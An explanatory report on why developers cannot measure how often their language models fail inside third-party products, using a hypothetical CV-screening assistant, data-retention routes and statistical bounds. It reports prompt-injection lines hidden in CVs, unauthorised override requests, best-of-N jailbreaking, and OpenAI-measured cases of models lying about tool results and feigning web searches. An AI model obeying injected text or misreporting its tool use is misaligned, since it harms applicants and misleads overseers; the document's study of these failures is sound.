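# Failure rates of AI models in third-party products their developers cannot observe

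## How companies build products on a model they did not make

Most companies that want a large language model in their product pay for access to one instead of training their own. The company that trained the model, called the developer, provides access through an API, an interface that lets the buyer's software send text to the model and get text back. The buyer adds its own instructions, documents and connections to other software, then sells the result to customers the developer never meets. This buyer is called an operator, and a person who uses its product is an end user. Developers also run their own products, usually chat apps, where they can watch how the model behaves. They know much less about what happens inside operators' products, including how often the model fails there.

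A hypothetical software firm builds an assistant that screens job applications. It buys access to a developer's model and sells the assistant to employers, whose recruiters upload CVs, ask questions about candidates and let the assistant write to those they reject. The firm, its customers and any figures given for them are invented, but products of this type exist. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) says that roughly 90% of employers "allegedly" use AI to filter and rank candidates.

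### What the operator adds

The simplest addition is a system prompt, text that the operator's software sends before anything the end user types. The screening assistant's might tell the model to compare each CV with the job description, to ignore age and nationality, and never to reveal one applicant's details to another. Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages*, a guide for companies that build on its Claude models, gives the order of a request: descriptions of the available tools, then the system prompt, then the conversation. Claude treats system text as coming from the operator and user messages as coming from the end user, and system text takes precedence when the two conflict. The guide warns operators not to paste retrieved documents or web pages into system text, because that would give a stranger's words the operator's authority.

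A chat app has its own system prompt. Anthropic's *System prompts* covers the instructions for Claude's website and phone apps, and notes that updates to them do not apply to the API. So a recruiter who pastes a CV into the chat app and one who opens it in the screening assistant may be using the same model with quite different instructions.

*Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), an audit of four open-weight models as CV screeners, shows how much the wording of a prompt can matter. In the tests, staff accounts without the necessary authority asked the model to waive a requirement or push a candidate through. These requests succeeded about 65% of the time at worst. That rate could fall to 1% when the prompt spelled out who could authorise what and marked off the rules from the rest of the text.

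An employer may hold thousands of CVs, too many to send with every question, so the firm adds retrieval. Its software cuts the CVs into passages and stores each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a recruiter asks a question, the software finds the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question and copies them into the request. The model stays the same, but it now answers from material that its developer did not choose and has probably never seen, including anything the search retrieved by mistake. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy in retrieval systems, describes how confidential text leaks when the search retrieves it, nothing filters it, and the model repeats it in the answer.

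An applicant can hide a line in a CV that asks the model to shortlist them. In the audit by Roy and colleagues, these requests worked about 96% of the time without protection and less than 6% of the time with the best method of separating CV text from the model's instructions. The operator chooses whether and how to separate them, and a user of the developer's chat app never sees that choice.

A tool lets the model's output have an effect outside the conversation. The firm describes a function to the model, such as one that sends a rejection email, and lists the inputs it needs: an address, a subject and a body. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, Claude outputs a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs, the firm's code carries out the operation, and the result goes back with the firm's next request to the model. Claude receives the description and the result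 but never the firm's code. The firm therefore decides whether a recruiter has to approve each email before it is sent, and Claude's request may look the same either way. Without the tool, a recruiter would see a bad paragraph on screen and could catch it, but a tool with no approval step sends it straight to an applicant.

None of these additions changes the model's weights, the numbers set during training, but fine-tuning does. The firm collects several hundred past decisions, each a CV paired with a recruiter's verdict, and trains the model further until its verdicts resemble the recruiters', including any prejudice in them. Google Cloud, which offers fine-tuning for its Gemini models, advises customers to use examples that match the data the model will handle in production. It describes the result as a new model that combines the newly learned parameters with the original, so a test of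 the original is not, strictly speaking, a test of the fine-tuned model.

Fine-tuning is getting harder to buy for some leading models. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026. On 6 January 2027 it will stop existing customers from starting new jobs, although tuned models will keep running until their base models retire. For Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting models, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists several Amazon and Meta models but only one Claude model, the old Claude 3 Haiku. A firm that wanted a tuned screener today would probably choose Gemini or a model whose weights it could download.

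A deployment is one operator's complete system: the model, the system prompt, the retrieval, the tools, any fine-tuning and the people who use them. Failures are properties of the deployment more than of the model, and small design choices can change them. For example, the same model will make different errors when asked for scores than when asked for comparisons. Roy and colleagues took a CV for a software job and removed three required qualifications. One model, MiniMax-M3, lowered its average score from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, but when asked for a plain yes or no, it shortlisted both versions every time. When shown two CVs side by side, all four models tested picked the stronger one more often if it came second, and two of them picked it less than half the time if it came first.

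Companies may also have to change their products when a developer retires a model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027 and recommends a GPT-6 model in its place. If the screening assistant ran on GPT-4.1, the firm would have to switch models, and whatever it had learned about the assistant's error rate would apply only to the old version.

### Who sees a failure

Suppose a recruiter asks the assistant to turn down an applicant and explain why. The search fetches passages from the applicant's CV and also from another person's, because the two CVs are similar. The model writes a courteous email that mentions the other person's eighteen months of medical leave, and the firm's code sends it.

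The developer may not receive this exchange in a form it can read, depending on how the software firm buys access. If it does, it sees two CVs, an instruction and a well-written email. Comparing candidates is a normal job for a screening assistant, and the text may not show that the email's recipient had no right to the second CV. The software firm is better placed to notice the failure because it knows that its retrieval was supposed to fetch one applicant at a time. It can check the email against the retrieved passages if it logs both and someone looks. The employer's recruiter sees a candidate marked as rejected and may never open the email.

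The applicant who gets the email sees the failure at once, but probably does not know which firm's software wrote it, let alone which model. The person whose medical leave was disclosed does not see the email. The applicant also cannot know how many emails went out that week, with or without such a mistake. Without that total, which is the denominator of the failure rate, a complaint is evidence that the failure happens but not of how often.

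### Counting failures

For the screening assistant, a failure here means any output or tool request that gives one applicant's personal data to someone with no right to it. A different definition would give a different count and would sometimes change which model looks worse. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) compares three definitions. The first counts only harmful answers, the second adds answers where the model should have refused, and the third adds gibberish. OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS produced gibberish 6.10% of the time, while Google's Gemma produced almost none but failed to refuse 14.14% of the time. Counting gibberish raises GPT-OSS's failure rate and barely changes Gemma's.

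The failure rate is the share of units in which the defined failure occurs, and the unit needs stating each time. For example, a hundred operators might each sell a screening product built on the same model. In one month, each product handles 10,000 requests in 1,000 sessions of ten. Two of the products have the retrieval fault, and each of them makes 30 disclosures across 20 sessions.

| Unit | Total in the month | With a failure | Failure rate |
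|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 1,000,000 | 60 | 0.006% |
| Session | 100,000 | 40 | 0.04% |
| Deployment | 100 | 2 | 2% |

The same sixty disclosures give rates that differ by a factor of more than 300. Multiplying the per-request rate by volume gives the expected number of disclosures, so if requests double next month and nothing else changes, the expected number is 120. But no single product has the average rate of 0.006%. The rate is zero in 98 products and 0.3%, fifty times the average, in the other two. An employer choosing a supplier would care far more about which group the supplier was in than about the average.

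A real case shows the same effect on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that 0.07% of weekly users, but only 0.01% of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. For heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, the figures were 0.15% of users and 0.03% of messages. These figures measure how often such conversations occur, not how often the model fails, since it may have answered well. But a reader who saw only the per-message figures would think the problem five to seven times smaller.

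### What a clean record supports

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reports that two thousand runs of a model typically produce no failures, and notes that this does not mean the failure rate is zero. A tester who finds no failures can still calculate an upper confidence bound, which is a ceiling on the failure rate computed by a method that is right in a stated share of samples, usually 95%.

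If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives a value very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three, and it works well once n is above 30. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it to surgeons who reported operations with no complications in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), and credited the formula to the statistician Hanley. By this rule, 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, since at a true rate of exactly 1 in 1,000, that many trials would produce no failures slightly less than 5% of the time. If only 2,000 trials are run without a failure, they support the claim that the rate is below 1.5 in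 1,000.

A clean test record is weak evidence for telling a true failure rate of 1 in 1,100 from one of 1 in a billion. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a clean run of 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely if the harm rate is 1 in 1,000 as it is if the rate is half that. Such a run should therefore barely change anyone's view of which rate is correct. Testing for rarer failures takes proportionally more trials.

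The rule also assumes that the checker catches every failure. If the checker misses half of them, 3,000 checks that find no failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 500.

Independence is the assumption that fits operators' products least well. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (2026) examined 202 conversations between four users and language models. Of 67 statistical relationships that looked significant when the analysis pooled every turn, 35 held up with the conversation as the independent unit and 26 with the user as the unit (a rough check, with only four users). Requests to the screening assistant are also correlated, because they share a system prompt, a search index and often a recruiter. If the 3,000 clean requests came from 300 sessions, and failures tend to affect whole sessions, it is safer to use n = 300, which gives a bound of 1 in 100 sessions.

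All 3,000 requests come from one product, so the sample contains only one deployment. The rule of three doesn't work for a sample that small, but the exact formula does, and it gives a 95% upper confidence bound of 95% on the share of deployments that are faulty. To bring that bound below 1%, a tester would need to draw 299 deployments at random, examine each thoroughly enough to judge whether it is faulty, and find no faults in any of them.

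The bound also covers only the population that the tester sampled. Kaur requires the test inputs to represent those the model will receive in use, and treats this as separate from sample size. If the software firm draws 3,000 requests at random from its customers' use in November, the bound applies to their use in that month. The developer could draw 3,000 requests from its own chat app, but the bound would then apply only to the chat app, where nobody has connected the firm's CV index or email tool.

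The company that can estimate the failure rate in a product like the screening assistant may not be the one responsible for doing so. The firm could sample its own requests without being required to give anyone an estimate, and a contract or a law could make a company responsible for the estimate even if it has no requests to sample.

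## What the developer can see on each route to its model

The firm that makes the screening assistant can reach a model by several routes, and how much of the recruiters' text the developer holds depends on which one it chooses. Anthropic offers Claude in its own apps, through an API on its own servers, and through cloud companies such as Amazon and Google. A firm that doesn't want any developer to receive its text can download another company's model and run it on its own machines.

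### Anthropic's own apps and API

When a recruiter pastes a CV into the Claude app on a personal plan, the text goes straight to Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, the company keeps data from consumer plans for 30 days, or five years if the user lets it train new models on the data.

The screening assistant's requests travel from the firm's server to Anthropic's. For API customers on ordinary terms, Anthropic deletes inputs and outputs within 30 days, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*. If an automated classifier flags a conversation as breaking the company's Usage Policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic's newer *API and data retention* says the company does not retain conversation content by default, except for certain models, but also calls 30 days the "standard" setting.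 Under either document, Anthropic has about a month at most to review an ordinary request that nothing flagged. If an applicant complains six weeks after a bad email, Anthropic will probably have no copy of the exchange.

### Zero data retention

Anthropic approves some customers for zero data retention, which means it does not store their prompts or Claude's answers after returning the response. The text still reaches Anthropic's servers, because the model runs there. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers for these customers, and it may keep a flagged session for up to two years, as it does for everyone else. If Claude wrote the email that disclosed another applicant's medical leave, a classifier result might be Anthropic's only record of it, and the classifiers would probably not flag a courteous rejection.

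The arrangement covers only some features of the API. If the screening firm uploads CVs through Anthropic's file storage, the files stay there until the firm deletes them or they expire. If it sends requests in overnight batches, Anthropic keeps them for 29 days.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has restricted zero data retention for its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, in order to catch misuse that shows up only across many requests. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six of them, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and sets a minimum retention period of 30 days on every platform that offers them. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker rewords the same request hundreds of times until one version gets past the model's safeguards. A check that discards each request after screening it would miss the pattern.

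Automated systems review the retained text by default, but people rarely do. For customers who previously had zero data retention, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that no employee can read retained conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation if, for instance, the automated systems flag it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic may therefore store text for 30 days without anyone there checking it for mistakes.

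Many banks and other regulated companies still found the 30 days hard to accept. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an alternative in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as work on cyberattacks or the use of stolen credentials. The alerts go to the customer's staff, and the design requires no human review by Anthropic, so Anthropic may never learn which alerts were right unless the customer tells it. OpenAI introduced a similar policy in August, according to The Stack.

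While Anthropic phases this system in, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal business applications. The screening firm might not qualify, because it sells its assistant to others, but Anthropic allows the companies behind certain products built on Claude to offer the option to their own eligible business customers, on agreed terms.

### Cloud platforms

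A firm that already keeps its data with Amazon may prefer to rent Claude through Bedrock. Amazon then handles the text on the customer's behalf, as the data processor, and its retention rules apply instead of Anthropic's. InfoQ (2026) reported that for every Claude model on Bedrock before Fable 5, the text stayed inside AWS and Anthropic never saw it. This guarantee helped Bedrock pass customers' legal and security reviews.

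Accounts of what changed with Fable 5 conflict. InfoQ quoted a warning from AWS in June that the data of customers who opted into retention would leave AWS's "data and security boundary". According to Anthropic's current documentation, which is more recent, retained data from Covered Models on Bedrock and Google Cloud's Agent Platform (Vertex AI in older documents) stays within the cloud provider's environment. But where the data is stored does not determine who can read it, because Anthropic's rules on automated review and on access to flagged conversations also cover Bedrock customers.

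The cloud company's name does not reliably show who receives the text. Amazon's customers can also buy a service called Claude Platform on AWS, where Anthropic is the data processor and applies the same retention policy as on its own API. Google Cloud offers one version of Claude that Google manages and another that Anthropic manages. In Microsoft's Foundry, Anthropic is the processor. An employer who knows only that the screening assistant "runs on Claude through AWS" cannot tell whether Anthropic receives its applicants' CVs.

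Anthropic also learns less about its own software when customers use it through these platforms. By default, its coding tool Claude Code sends operational metrics and error reports when used through the direct API, but in most set-ups it sends neither when used through Bedrock, Google Cloud, Foundry or Claude Platform on AWS. These data cover things like speed and reliability and do not include the customer's code.

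### Downloadable weights

The weights of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemma are available for download, unlike Claude's. If the screening firm runs one of these models on its own servers, the developer receives no requests, so it cannot run a classifier on the text and has no account to suspend. It may know how many people have downloaded the model, but one copy could serve a hobbyist or screen a million applicants. The firm can also fine-tune its copy without telling anyone, and the developer may not even know that the product exists.

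| Route | Who processes the text | How long the text stays |
|---|---|---|
| Claude apps, consumer plans | Anthropic | 30 days, or 5 years if the user allows training |
| Direct API, ordinary terms | Anthropic | Up to 30 days, or up to 2 years if flagged |
| Direct API, zero data retention | Anthropic | Not stored after the response, unless flagged or required by law |
| Direct API, Covered Models on standard terms | Anthropic | At least 30 days |
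| Bedrock or Google-managed Claude, other models | The cloud company | Depends on the cloud company's rules |
| Bedrock or Google-managed Claude, Covered Models on standard terms | The cloud company | At least 30 days |
| Downloaded weights | The operator or its hosting company | As long as the operator chooses |

### What the text leaves out

A developer can miss a failure because it never receives the text, as with downloaded weights or an older Claude model on Bedrock. It can also receive the text but have no right to keep it or let its staff read it. Even a developer that could read all the text would miss many failures, because the text doesn't show who the end user is, what a tool actually did or what happened afterwards.

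This last problem also affects Anthropic's own app. If a recruiter asks the app to summarize a CV and rejects the candidate because of an error in the summary, Anthropic has the summary and perhaps the CV, but no record of the rejection.

How much Anthropic can see of a tool's work depends largely on whose computer runs the tool. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's own containers, Anthropic keeps the container data for up to 30 days and could check what the code did. When the screening firm's own software sends an email, the result that comes back may only confirm that the email was sent. Operators can give Anthropic some context about their customers through an API feature called user profiles, but a profile holds only descriptive data and would not show whose medical history an email was allowed to mention.

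Whether the developer can see a failure therefore depends on the kind of failure as well as the route. If Claude answered a recruiter in gibberish over the direct API, anyone who read the exchange could count it as a failure. The medical-leave email, sent over the same API, could pass for an ordinary rejection. Under zero data retention, an automated check could in principle catch the gibberish as it passed through, but nobody could later confirm that the check was right.

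### What the usage studies sampled

Developers have published large studies of how people use their models, and these show what a company can learn from the text it does hold. For Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), the company analysed 1 million conversations from the Free and Pro plans of Claude.ai, its chat app. Clio is a system that lets analysts study conversations without reading them, and Claude itself carries out all four of its steps:

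1. It extracts attributes from each conversation, such as the topic, the language and the number of turns.
2. It groups conversations with similar themes.
3. It writes a title and a summary for each group, leaving out private details.
4. It arranges the groups in a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

A recruiter's chat about two candidates might end up in a group about comparing job applicants, within a larger group about hiring. In the 2024 sample, web and mobile app development made up over 10% of conversations, and education made up over 7%.

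Clio protects privacy by hiding groups with too few users or conversations. This makes it poor at finding rare failures, since a fault in one operator's product could easily fall below the threshold. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* describes a second version for safety work, whose results a small number of authorised staff can trace to individual accounts. Anthropic also runs this version on some of its direct API traffic, but excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

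Clio also revealed errors in Anthropic's existing safety classifiers. They sometimes missed harmful content when a user asked for a translation, and they sometimes flagged job seekers who wanted advice on their own CVs, because the text contained personal information. Almost everything a screening assistant handles contains personal information, so a high number of flags on its traffic could mean very little. The assistant could also send emails to the wrong people without raising many flags.

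The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on the tasks people give to Claude, added API traffic in September 2025. The API data cover only requests sent directly to Anthropic, which it calls the first-party API, and not those sent through Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex (Massenkoff, Lyubich and colleagues, March 2026). In the January edition, the chat app data came only from the Free and Pro plans, according to Anthropic's *Data Documentation* (2026), so they left out companies that buy the app for their staff.

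OpenAI's study *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, had a narrower scope. It drew on consumer accounts and excluded business plans, the API, and users who had opted out of letting OpenAI train on their messages. It is useful evidence about ChatGPT, but it includes no data from operators' products.

Researchers outside these companies have access to less data. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which three outside groups designed their own studies of Claude use. Anthropic collected the data and gave the groups aggregate results to analyse.

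The Economic Index contains something close to a failure rate. For each sampled conversation, from both the app and the API, Claude judges whether the task succeeded. But it judges only from the transcript, so the medical-leave email could easily count as a success.

### How app use and API use differ

Despite these gaps, the index shows that people use Claude differently through the API than on Claude.ai. Anthropic calls a conversation automated if the user hands over a task with little or no further input, and augmented if the user works through it with Claude, for example by revising drafts or asking for explanations. In the September 2025 edition, Anthropic classed 77% of business use through the API as automated, compared with about 50% of use on Claude.ai.

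| Measure | Claude.ai | Direct API | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated use | about 50% | 77% | August 2025 |
| Computer and mathematical tasks | 34% | 46% | November 2025 |
| Share of use in the ten most common tasks | 19% | 33% | February 2026 |

The 77% is out of date. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) still described API use as mostly automated, while the automated share on Claude.ai had fallen to 45%. In the March edition, Anthropic (2026) reported that automation had "decreased sharply" in the API data but gave no figure in the main text. It also described API workflows as far more likely than app conversations to be directive, meaning that the user gives an instruction and Claude carries it out with little back-and-forth.

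The drop may have little to do with operators' products. Claude Code had grown to a large share of the sampled API traffic by February, and it splits a coding job into many small requests that the index labels as separate tasks. The API sample therefore mixes products like the screening assistant with heavy use of Anthropic's own tool, and a change in that mix could move the average even if no operator changed anything.

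The newest edition, from June 2026, gives no automated share for the API in its main text. It compares Claude Code with Anthropic's other apps, chat and Cowork, a tool for longer office tasks. Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average was 0.37 points higher in Claude Code. About a third of the difference came from people producing different things there, and the rest came from people delegating more of the same kind of work. The median conversation in which people wrote a blog post or article in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had one human prompt.

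Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher among conversations that used the mid-range Sonnet models, so the gap is not due only to its users choosing the most capable models far more often. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

This matters for failure rates because each round of back-and-forth gives a person a chance to catch a mistake. A recruiter who goes through 13 drafts of a rejection letter will probably notice another applicant's name in it, but one who approves 50 letters with a single instruction may not. The autonomy score does not measure failures, and all three products in the comparison belong to Anthropic. Still, if people work this differently across one company's products, there is little reason to expect the chat app to resemble a screening tool that another company designed.

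### The size of the hidden share

These studies don't allow an estimate of how much of Claude's use is hidden from Anthropic. The index gives percentages within its samples, such as the 1 million conversations that the March edition drew from both Claude.ai and the direct API, but sample size doesn't show how much traffic each route carries. The sample also excludes requests through Bedrock, so the studies don't give Claude's total use either.

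An estimate would need request counts from Anthropic and the cloud companies, the share of API traffic under zero data retention, and a definition of the failure. Anthropic could treat most of the direct API traffic it stores as visible if the failure were gibberish. But if the failure were personal data sent to the wrong applicant, it would have to count nearly all of the screening assistant's requests as hidden, whichever route the firm had chosen.

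## What a failure rate on visible traffic says about the rest

A developer that has checked the traffic it can see may want to state a failure rate for everything its model handles. The overall rate is a weighted average:

p = w·v + (1 − w)·h

Here p is the overall failure rate, w is the visible share of requests, v is the failure rate among visible requests, and h is the failure rate among hidden ones. The developer can estimate v from a sample and may know w roughly, but it has no data on h.

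Suppose a developer wants to know how often its model answers in gibberish, which is recognisable from the text alone. It can judge 60% of its requests, so w is 0.6. It draws 30,000 of these at random and finds no gibberish. By the rule of three, v is below 0.01%, provided that the requests are independent. The visible requests then add at most 0.006% to the overall rate. The sample contains no hidden requests, so they could add up to 40%, and the overall rate could be just over 40%.

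The 40% is not believable, because operators whose products produced nothing but gibberish would complain or leave. But this reasoning uses outside knowledge about h, and it applies only to failures that customers notice. It does not rule out a high rate of polite emails that reveal another applicant's medical leave. For that failure, w is close to zero, so the ceiling on the overall rate is close to 100%.

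### Bounds without assumptions

In 1989 the economist Charles Manski proposed that researchers with missing data begin by assuming nothing about the missing part, which gives a range instead of a single estimate. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) shows that the range is as wide as the share of outcomes that are missing, which is 40 percentage points in the example. Economists call the ends of this range worst-case bounds because they are the most extreme values the data allow.

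Checking more visible requests barely changes these bounds. If the developer checked 3 million and again found no gibberish, v would be below 1 in a million, and the overall rate could still be 40%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020), a review of this field, explains that a larger sample reduces sampling error, but only a better kind of data, such as data with fewer missing values, narrows the worst-case range. If the developer could judge 90% of its requests, the ceiling would fall to about 10%. To get it below 1 in 1,000 without assuming anything about h, the developer would need to be able to judge more than 99.9% of them.

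Bounds this wide frustrate people who need a number. The statistician William Cochran tried worst-case bounds on surveys with missing answers in 1953 but abandoned them because they were often so conservative, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023). Narrowing the bounds requires assumptions, and according to Manski's principle of decreasing credibility, quoted in *Model-Agnostic Covariate-Assisted Inference on Partially Identified Causal Effects* (2023), stronger assumptions make a conclusion less credible.

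The formula at least shows how much the developer must assume about h. To claim an overall rate below 1 in 1,000, or 0.1%, the developer must assume that h is below (0.1% − 0.006%) / 0.4, which is 0.235%. That is 23.5 times the ceiling on v, so the claim could be true even if the hidden products fail considerably more often than the visible ones.

A random sample of the hidden traffic could replace this assumption with evidence. If about 1,280 independently drawn requests contained no failures, the ceiling on h would be 0.235%. (Each of the two ceilings holds in 95% of samples, so both hold in at least 90%.) That sample would be more useful than millions of extra visible requests, but the developer cannot draw it without help from operators.

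### Assumptions that narrow the range

The simplest assumption is that h equals v. Statisticians would say that the hidden outcomes are then missing at random. Under this assumption, the overall rate in the example is below 0.01%, about 4,000 times lower than the worst case from the same data. *Coping with Inductive Risk* notes that this assumption gives a single answer but may make it much less credible.

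The failure rate on visible traffic, v, is an unreliable guide to the rate on hidden traffic, h, because requests do not become hidden at random. An operator may ask for zero data retention because it handles medical or financial records, and a product that handles many such records could disclose more of them by mistake. But a bank may also test its products more thoroughly than a small start-up does. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so h could be higher or lower than v.

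A developer could test the assumption when a change in its terms makes hidden traffic visible, as Anthropic's 30-day minimum for its most capable models did for some customers in June 2026. If those customers' failure rate were close to everyone else's, that would be some evidence for h = v, though only for those customers and only for failures that an automated check can recognise.

A weaker assumption is that h is at most k times v, for some number k that the developer is willing to defend. Using the ceiling of 0.01% for v, the example gives these results:

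| Assumption | Ceiling on h | Ceiling on the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| h equals v | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| h is at most 10 times v | 0.1% | 0.046% |
| h is at most 23.5 times v | 0.235% | 0.1% |
| h is at most 100 times v | 1% | 0.41% |
| None | 100% | 40% |

It is hard to justify any particular k. Even a factor as large as 23.5 may be too small, because in the audit of CV screeners by Roy and colleagues, the wording of the prompt alone changed the success rate of unauthorised requests by a factor of up to 65. Those requests were deliberate attempts to get round the rules, though, and ordinary failures may vary less.

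Multiplying also doesn't work when a failure cannot happen in the visible traffic. A chat app with no email tool cannot email a rejection to the wrong applicant, so v for that failure is zero, and any multiple of v is also zero.

### Reweighting

A developer might try to estimate h by sorting requests into types, measuring each type's failure rate in the visible traffic, and averaging those rates, weighted by each type's share of the hidden traffic. It would need to know those shares, perhaps from the cloud companies or a survey of operators. It would also have to assume that each type of request fails equally often in visible and hidden traffic.

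Suppose the developer has worked out the following mix, and for simplicity suppose it knows the visible failure rates exactly:

| Type of request | Share of visible traffic | Share of hidden traffic | Visible failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 90% | 40% | 0.01% |
| With documents | 10% | 40% | 0.1% |
| With an email tool | 0% | 20% | No data |

The failure rate on visible traffic is 0.019%. To reweight it, the developer multiplies each request type's contribution by its share of hidden traffic divided by its share of visible traffic. Document requests then count four times as much, and text-only requests less than half as much. The calculation can't be done for requests that use the email tool, because they make up 20% of hidden traffic but don't appear in visible traffic.

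Because the developer has never seen an email request, the hidden failure rate h could be anywhere from 0.044%, if those requests never fail, to just over 20%, if they always do. Dropping the last row and averaging the other two would give 0.055%, but that assumes email requests fail at the average rate of the other two types. Reweighting still lowers the ceiling on h from 100% to just over 20% and, with w at 0.6, the ceiling on the overall rate from 40% to about 8%.

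*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) deals with the same gap in a different setting, where an analyst uses records made under one decision rule to predict the results of another. When the old rule never took the action in question, the analyst can fill in the lowest and highest possible outcomes, which gives a version of Manski's bounds. The paper also considers assuming smoothness, meaning that similar cases have similar outcomes, but this would be risky for tools. A request to save a draft email and a request to send one may differ by a single word, yet only the second can send someone's medical history to a stranger.

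The document row is also less reliable than it looks. It includes requests both from someone who uploads one CV to a chat app and from a recruiter whose software searches 10,000 CVs, but only the recruiter can get a passage from the wrong person's CV because of a search error. If the developer put these two uses in separate rows, the recruiter's row would be another with no visible data.

### Many requests from few operators

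So far the example has treated the 30,000 visible requests as independent. Suppose instead that they came from 30 operators, with 1,000 requests each. The within-operator correlation measures how strongly an operator's requests tend to succeed or fail together. It is 0 if one request's failure makes the operator's other requests no more likely to fail, and 1 if each operator's requests either all fail or all succeed.

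Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the sample size by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of requests per operator and ρ is the correlation. With m = 1,000 and ρ = 0.05, the design effect is about 51. The 30,000 requests then carry about as much information as 590 independent ones, and the ceiling on v rises from 0.01% to about 0.5%. The visible traffic alone could add 0.3 percentage points to the overall rate, so the developer could not claim a rate below 0.1% even if it knew that hidden requests never failed.

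If all the failures come from a few faulty products, the correlation roughly equals the failure rate inside those products, so a correlation of 0.05 means that a faulty product fails on about one request in twenty. This allows a rough check of the 0.5%. A thousand requests would almost certainly expose such a product, so if the sample contains no failures, none of the 30 products was faulty. But 9.5% of all products could still be faulty, and if each fails on 5% of requests, the overall failure rate is just under 0.5%.

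| Correlation | Failure rate inside a faulty product | Equivalent independent requests | Ceiling on v |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Same in every product | 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 0.003 | 0.3% | 7,500 | 0.04% |
| 0.05 | 5% | 590 | 0.5% |
| 1 | 100% | 30 | about 10% |

The developer cannot estimate the correlation from a sample with no failures, so it has to assume a value or borrow one from another kind of failure that did occur. It can reduce the problem by sampling more operators. If the 30,000 requests came from 3,000 operators, with ten each, they would be equivalent to about 20,700 independent requests at a correlation of 0.05. Taking 100,000 requests from each of the original 30 operators would raise the equivalent number only from 590 to 600.

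### OpenAI's replays of ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI has used first-party traffic to forecast how often a new model will misbehave, and has then compared the forecasts with what happened. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe the method, which builds on a post that three of them published in December 2025. "Deployment" in their title means the release of a model, not one operator's product. The method has five steps:

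1. OpenAI draws conversations with an existing model at random and removes identifying details.
2. It cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. The new model writes the next reply.
4. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, checks the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as hateful content or invented tool results. The share of replies with each kind is the forecast.
5. After release, the same checks on real conversations show how accurate the forecast was.

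The main study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5 models, from August 2025 to March 2026. It left out all API traffic, ChatGPT Enterprise, the coding tool Codex, users who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and any conversation with a file attached. The sample therefore contains no requests from a product like the screening assistant. Even a recruiter's ChatGPT conversation would be left out if it included an uploaded CV.

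Within ChatGPT, the forecasts were fairly good. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the forecast got the direction right 84% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the forecast rate of lying about tools was 198 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 207, up from 65 for the previous model.

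The least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. Across all 20 categories, the GPT-5.4 forecasts were no better on average than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the last one. They were more accurate than that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which is where a forecast is most useful. OpenAI also says the method cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages.

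To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The replays should have reproduced its real failure rates, and the gap between the two accounted for most of the largest errors. Without that gap, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This suggests that the change in the mix of conversations added little error, but the test covered only the change from one version of ChatGPT to the next, a few months apart. Williams and colleagues treat their forecasts as conditional on the traffic sampled, and warn against reading them as evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do.

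The statistics would also need adjusting for API traffic. The paper calculates its error bars as if each sampled reply were independent, which is probably close enough for ChatGPT, where no one user accounts for much of the sample. But on the API, one operator can send millions of requests with the same system prompt, so the replies may not be independent.

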